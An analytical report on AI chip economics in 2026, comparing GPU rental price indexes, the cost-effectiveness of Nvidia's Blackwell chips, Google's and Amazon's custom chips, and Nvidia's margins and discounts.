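Rents can also be used to check whether the newer chip is still cheaper per FLOP. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200's peak FP16 throughput is about 2.3 times the H100's, and the B300's is about the same as the B200's, so these Blackwell chips are cheaper per FLOP only if their rent is less than about 2.3 times the H100's. The posted prices in the table come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers.

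| Measure | H100 | Blackwell | Ratio of rents | Blackwell's FLOP per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite, about April 2026 | $2.82 | $3.68 (B200) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Implied rental prices, November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | $9.52 (B200) | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Posted on-demand median, November 2026 | $3.92 | $7.99 (B200) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Posted reserved median, November 2026 | $3.26 | $5.02 (B300) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

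The spring figure is close to the advantage that Epoch AI's purchase prices imply for the GB200. By late November, the result varied with the measure used. By the measure closest to actual deals, a dollar bought 30% fewer FLOP on the newer chip.

Even so, the B200 can be a good deal. It has more than twice the H100's memory and can calculate with four-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. In an article on who profits from AI, SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as Hopper chips did a year earlier, a gain that includes better software. A customer who runs models could therefore sensibly pay 3.2 times the H100's rent, even though that buys fewer peak FLOP per dollar. For training, SemiAnalysis thinks the H100 can still be the better value.

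The H200 is a reason for caution about the November readings, though. It has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 and differs mainly in its larger, faster memory. It costs 18% more to rent than the H100 at posted prices, but 2.3 times as much at implied prices, after a 14.7% rise in a single week. Better memory justifies some premium, but one that large seems to reflect a thin market more than the memory's value to renters.

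Token prices fell even though GPU rents rose. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, so token prices relative to chip rents fell by about two thirds. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Estimates of algorithmic progress that adjust token prices for a steady decline in hardware costs would be wrong for 2026, because rents rose.

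### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The index gives more weight to larger deals, while the advertised rate is a plain median of 36 listings from 34 providers (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A small cloud that advertises H100s at $5 an hour but rents out almost none can move the median while barely affecting the index, so the 29% gap doesn't measure the usual discount.

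Rental prices also depend on the type of contract. For the group of GPUs that includes the H100, Sarı found spot prices about 46% below on-demand prices at the same provider. Longer commitments usually come with a discount too, but a shortage can reverse that. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate for long contracts to make sure they got chips.

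On-demand prices are especially poor at showing a shortage. Providers rarely change them, so when demand rises, the GPUs run out before the price moves. In SemiAnalysis's table, the on-demand range stays at $2.20 to $3.00 from October to January, and from February on-demand GPUs are sold out. The composite, which gives extra weight to the largest clouds, fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while the price of one-year contracts rose 38%, so a researcher relying on the composite would have missed the shortage. In November, Sarı could still confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings.

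A rental price index can also change because the sample of GPUs changes. In Sarı's index, the median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The second figure is the midpoint between AMD's MI300X at $2.92 and Nvidia's B200 at $7.99. Cloud companies had hardly begun to offer Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 in October 2024, so most of the apparent increase comes from new products entering the group.

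Data providers report different rental price increases even for the same chip over the same three months. According to Сизов, Ornn's B200 price rose 40%, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis's rose 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market. It sells the full version of its data to institutional subscribers, helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, and checks its contract index partly against deals it arranged. In an article on lending against GPUs, it presents its index as one of very few good ones. This interest doesn't imply a bias in one direction, because a seller of data gains from attention whichever way rents move, and the firm did report the November cuts. But its commentary in the spring described larger increases than its index showed. It said one-year rents passed $2 in late January, had risen 15% to 20% by late February, and were heading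 for another 15% to 20% in March. Those increases would bring rents to at least $2.65, well above the index's $2.35.

Its rivals are in a similar position, since Silicon Data has a sister company that brokers computing. The one-year contract series is still the best public measure of the trend in what most renters pay, because most rentals by value are on contract. But it relies on a survey of more than 100 market participants, including cloud companies, which benefit when reported rents are high.

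### Scarcity in a competitive market

At least 75 companies rent out much the same Nvidia chips, so no single neocloud has much power over price. A 38% rise in rental prices across such a market in five months suggests scarcity.

The size of Blackwell rents supports the same conclusion. At 80% use, a B200 rented at $9.52 an hour brings in about $67,000 a year, nearly twice a purchase price of $35,000. If anyone could buy and run B200s at that price, new owners would enter the market until rents fell, but they also need an allocation from Nvidia and a data center with power. A series based on purchase prices therefore overstated how much computing a dollar bought in 2026 for those who could not get chips directly. The error is smaller for large buyers with five-year contracts, and a B200 is unlikely to earn $9.52 an hour for four years.

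Customers pay such rents because they can earn more than that from the chips. SemiAnalysis puts the price of large amounts of computing available soon at up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year, or about $12 per GPU-hour on GB300s. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic could take in over $100 billion per gigawatt per year by selling access to models running on those chips.

Scarcity in the rental market does not rule out market power at Nvidia. When H100 rents bottomed out in October 2025, neoclouds were competing hard and some were probably not covering their full costs, yet Nvidia's margin that quarter was 73.4%. If that margin had come only from scarcity, a slack rental market should have reduced it. This evidence is imperfect because the slack was in Hopper chips, and Nvidia was by then selling mostly Blackwell.

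Nvidia also influences how competitive the rental market is. It guarantees some neoclouds' revenue, and in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, argues that Nvidia's chief executive is funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world". Many small customers have less bargaining power than a few giant ones, especially when the giants are designing their own chips. Competition among neoclouds may therefore help Nvidia keep its margin.

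## Do custom chips make computing cheaper, or only change how it is counted?

Google, Amazon and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI chips, and all three also design their own. A company that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's margin but pays for the design and for its manufacturing partners' margins. Custom chips could therefore raise the amount of computing a dollar buys even if Nvidia never cut its prices. They also make price-performance harder to measure, because a chip that a company designs and keeps for itself has no market price.

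### Who makes the chips and who can use them

Google has used its own tensor processing units (TPUs) since 2015. Broadcom co-designs them and TSMC manufactures them. The seventh generation is the TPU v7, or Ironwood, and the eighth has two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, growing faster than the number of chips because the newer ones are more powerful.

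Until recently, most outsiders could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Google first booked revenue from TPUs delivered to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026 (台灣產經新聞網, *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI research gets the chips first, followed by products such as Search and then cloud customers. In October, OpenAI was planning to buy TPUs, and Oracle announced that it would rent them out from 2027. Parekh counts roughly $400 billion of TPU-related commitments and plans in Anthropic's securities filing. Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027 (정, *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*, 2026).

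Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with help from chip-design firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra* that the current chip is Trainium3 and that Trainium4 is due in 2027. SemiAnalysis counts just under a million of the older Trainium2 chips running in Amazon's largest campus. Customers rent Trainium through Amazon's cloud. Amazon plans to sell it directly from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

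Meta uses its custom chip, MTIA, internally to run the ranking and recommendation models behind its ads and feeds (Rijo's *Explaining MTIA* (2026)). Meta designs the chip with Broadcom, and TSMC makes it. The fourth generation, code-named Iris, was due to enter production in September 2026 to supplement, not replace, the Nvidia and AMD chips that Meta buys (The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026)). Epoch AI's spending-weighted series leaves out MTIA. The omission probably matters little so far, because Meta makes far fewer custom chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

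### Procurement cost against sale price

For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at 2.33 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. The ratio is 4.38 for Trainium2 and 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e. By these figures, a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much peak performance from Google's chip as from the GB300.

But Epoch AI prices the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia and the custom chips at procurement cost, which leaves out any margin for Google or Amazon. The TPU v6e's peak speed is close to the H100's, so a score of 5.88 implies a procurement cost of a little over $4,000, compared with $26,000 for the H100. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the custom chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

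One way to compare custom chips with Nvidia's on equal terms is to suppose that Google and Amazon sold theirs at a margin. Performance per dollar would then be multiplied by one minus the margin, as it is for Nvidia's chips.

| Margin over procurement cost | TPU v6e | Trainium2 | GB300 at sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's figures) | 5.88 | 4.38 | 2.33 |
| 25% | 4.41 | 3.29 | 2.33 |
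| 47% | 3.12 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 60% | 2.35 | 1.75 | 2.33 |
| 75% | 1.47 | 1.10 | 2.33 |

If Trainium2 and the TPU v6e were priced at a 75% margin, about what Nvidia earns, both would deliver much less performance per dollar than the GB300. Trainium2 would match the GB300 at a margin of about 47%, and the TPU v6e would match it at about 60%.

Assuming a 75% margin is harsh on the custom chips, though, because their procurement cost already includes a margin for the partners. If Broadcom kept half of what Google pays for a TPU, adding a 75% margin for Google would bring the combined margin to 87.5%. The GB300 also came out later than either custom chip, so it should be better value at equal margins.

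The exercise also omits costs that would lower the custom chips' performance per dollar. Nvidia's customers pay for chip design through Nvidia's margin, whereas procurement cost excludes Google's and Amazon's design work. Epoch AI's table implies that Google had spent about $10 billion on TPU v6e chips by the end of 2025 and Amazon about $5.7 billion on Trainium2. Adding $1 billion of design cost would lower performance per dollar by about 9% for TPU v6e and 15% for Trainium2. Google and Amazon also have to write software that Nvidia supplies with its chips.

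The TPU v6e's cost is low partly because it has less memory. It has two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while an H100 has five, and peak FLOP/s per dollar does not adjust for this difference.

### How a shift in spending moves the average

Buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's series in the last quarter of 2025. If they had moved a tenth of that from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would have risen by about 15%, with no new technology and no change in any price. If the shift had taken a year, it would have raised that year's growth rate from 32% to 52%. If the TPU had been priced at a 60% margin, the same shift would have left the average almost unchanged.

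So far, this effect hasn't inflated the trend. For Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300), average performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.5-fold for the full series. The other chips, including custom chips, AMD's, Chinese chips and Nvidia's versions for China, raised the average by about 22% at the start but only 9% at the end. Their share of spending fell from 31% to 20% over that period as Nvidia's sales grew.

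That may have reversed in 2026. The computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing about 26% a quarter, while that of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter. A series that keeps pricing TPUs at procurement cost would then show faster progress, partly because TPUs make up a larger share of the computing power sold.

Direct sales, by contrast, lower measured performance per dollar. If Google sells a TPU to Anthropic instead of keeping it, the series should use the price Anthropic pays. At a 20% margin, that price is 25% higher than Google's procurement cost, so the chip's measured performance per dollar is a fifth lower than if Google had kept it.

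### Owners, buyers and renters

Custom chips do make computing cheaper for Google, but by less than the chip prices suggest. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated in *TPUv7* that a TPU v7 costs Google 44% less to own and run than a GB200, counting the server, network and other costs. Its peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google gets about 1.6 times as much peak performance per dollar.

When computing is scarce, even that overstates the benefit. Google can't rent out a TPU that it is using itself, so the TPU's true cost to Google is the rent it gives up. In July 2026, Google said that demand exceeded its capacity and that it would rent more computing from other companies for a while. At that point, an extra hour of computing cost Google the market price, regardless of what it had paid for its TPUs.

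A cloud customer saves only as much as the chip's owner passes on. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays $1.60 per TPU-hour, about 30% below the hourly cost of a GB200. At that price, Anthropic gets about 1.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as it would from a GB200. The same figures imply that Google's own cost was about $1.28 an hour and its margin 20%. But Anthropic is a favored customer, and $1.60 was at the low end of the prices Patel and colleagues had heard. A customer paying about $2.06 an hour would get no more peak performance per dollar than from a GB200.

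Rents are a more equal basis for comparing the chips than Epoch AI's prices, because they include every supplier's profit margin. The table below lists rents alongside the hourly cost of owning each chip. The last column is per PFLOP/s (1,000 TFLOP/s) of peak FP8 speed, based on the makers' specifications. The ownership costs are SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimates, including those in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T*.

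| Chip | Who pays | Cost per hour | Cost per PFLOP/s for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | Google, for its own use | $1.03 | $0.22 |
| TPU v7 | Outside buyer | about $1.21 | $0.26 |
| Trainium3 | Owner | $1.05 | $0.42 |
| GB200 | Large cloud company | $1.86 | $0.37 |
| GB300 | Large cloud company | $2.31 | $0.46 |
| TPU v7 | Anthropic, renting (late 2025) | $1.60 | $0.35 |
| H100 | One-year renter (October 2025) | $1.70 | $0.86 |
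| B200 | Renter, SemiAnalysis composite (about April 2026) | $3.68 | $0.82 |

By this measure the TPU is cheaper than Nvidia's chips for both owners and renters. Some of the difference in rents comes from Anthropic's very large order, which a customer renting a few hundred H100s can't match. The table has no rent for Trainium3, but it costs its owner slightly more per unit of peak speed than a GB200 does.

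The outside buyer's cost is only 18 cents an hour above Google's own. If hardware makes up at least half of Google's hourly cost, Google's margin on a sale is at most about 26%. Large customers who buy TPUs therefore seem to get most of the saving. Patel and colleagues valued the 400,000 TPUs in the first direct deal, sold in finished racks, at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. For comparison, TechSpot cites SemiAnalysis estimates of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 and about $53,000 for a GB200.

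Companies that could make such savings own most AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. But much of that capacity is Nvidia hardware, and the AI developers who rent it pay the price the cloud company sets.

### Has competition lowered Nvidia's prices?

Custom chips could also help people who never use them, by forcing Nvidia to charge less. Patel and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet without installing any of Google's TPUs. In their account, the threat of losing OpenAI to Google led Nvidia to offer an equity investment instead of a price cut, which would have lowered its gross margin and alarmed its shareholders.

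The 30% is best read as an upper limit. When Nvidia buys OpenAI shares at a fair price, the shares are worth as much as the cash OpenAI receives, so its chips are no cheaper. The investment works as a discount only to the extent that Nvidia pays more than other investors would, or offers money that OpenAI couldn't raise elsewhere.

Support for borrowing is easier to count as a discount. In August 2026, according to Parekh, Nvidia promised over $100 billion of credit support to help finance an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. If such a guarantee cut the interest rate on a four-year loan from 15% to 7%, the yearly payments would fall by about 15%, the same as with a 15% price cut. Nvidia takes on the risk that OpenAI fails to pay, but this doesn't reduce its reported gross margin.

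A steady gross margin of about 75% therefore can't rule out hidden discounts, but their total size is limited. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories, against revenue of well over $300 billion in the year to October 2026. Even if the whole $50 billion had been a gift in that one year, it would have lowered the average price by at most about a sixth. The true figure must be far smaller, since Nvidia holds shares in return. Other customers got nothing from these deals.

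There is little sign that custom chips are putting pressure on the prices everyone else pays. Nvidia sells all it can make and plans to raise prices in early 2027. A cheaper rival can't take many sales from a company whose customers are already waiting for chips. Other GPU makers haven't changed this either. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to shift the market.

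OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs suggests that Nvidia's concessions have limits. After OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, Nvidia struck another deal with the company, and OpenAI then said it wasn't planning to use Google's chips. It later decided to buy them, even after the Ohio agreement.

### Total cost per unit of useful work

Nvidia argues that chip price is the wrong way to compare its products with cheaper rivals. Customers want trained models and generated tokens, and they also pay for power, buildings and engineers. If a faster chip gets more work out of the same data center, it can lower the total cost of that work even if the chip itself is much more expensive.

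Even between Nvidia's own chips, performance per dollar depends on how fast each user receives tokens, so no single number can describe it. In SemiAnalysis's tests of a DeepSeek model, a GB200 costs 8% more per hour than a B200. When each user receives 75 tokens a second, the GB200 produces a million tokens for $0.043 and the B200 for $0.061. At 110 tokens a second, the B200 is cheaper, at $0.083 against $0.136 for the GB200.

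In one comparison, total cost favored Google's TPU over Nvidia's GPUs. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran an open Qwen model at FP8 on the TPU v7 and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. At an outside buyer's costs and 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, and 77% more with Google's own costs.

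Those results come with practical caveats. At the 20-token setting, users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token on the TPU and 3.8 seconds on the B200. The TPU v7 can't calculate natively in FP4, so Nvidia keeps its lead wherever customers accept the lower precision. Nvidia's rack-sized GB300 system also had an advantage of about 30% at medium response times when separate groups of chips processed the prompt and generated the answer. Google does this internally, but its software for outside customers could not yet do it well.

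Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in November 2026 on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark replays real coding sessions, in which the median request contains about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Faisal (2026) notes in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the figures are a preview and exclude Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. The GB300 also returned its first token sooner.

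Nearly all of Trainium3's 2.28-fold advantage in performance per dollar comes from its lower cost. A GB300 costs $2.31 an hour, 2.2 times as much as a Trainium3 at $1.05, while Trainium3 is only about 4% faster. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) credit the chip's design as well as Amazon's cheap supply chain, and the specifications support them. Trainium3 has about half the GB300's peak FP8 speed, yet it did slightly more work on this test. The two chips are almost equal in peak FLOP/s per dollar.

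For training, the comparison depends on how much of its peak speed each chip achieves. Patel and colleagues take 30% as typical for Nvidia's chips and think Anthropic could reach 40% on TPUs, which would make its cost per useful FLOP 52% lower than on a GB300. The costs would be equal if Anthropic reached only 19% on TPUs. The 40% figure is a forecast about one unusually skilled customer, and a company without engineers who know TPUs might do much worse.

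These benchmarks count against Nvidia's claim that its chips have the lowest total cost, at least for large owners running models at moderate speeds. However, they all use SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, and actual rents in 2026 were often several times higher.

### The same factories

Custom chips face the same shortage as Nvidia's GPUs. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all draw on the same limited capacity for advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data can divide that capacity among the four. Analysts cut their forecast of 2026 TPU output from about 4 million chips to 3 million because TSMC lacked packaging capacity, 台灣產經新聞網 reported. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough supply from TSMC.

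When memory and packaging are the bottleneck, each TPU uses some that could have gone into an Nvidia chip. Making a TPU instead of an Nvidia chip changes who earns the margin, but it adds to the world's computing only if the TPU does more work with the same components. Google can save billions of dollars by using TPUs without the total supply of computing growing much faster.

Rising memory prices also cause a larger percentage increase in the price of chips bought at cost. If memory makes up half of a chip's production cost, as it does for the B200, and memory prices double, a company buying the chip at cost pays 50% more. A customer buying from a seller with a 75% margin pays 12.5% more if the seller passes on only the extra cost. With Epoch AI's figures, these increases would shrink the TPU v6e's advantage over the GB300 from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold, even if neither chip changed.
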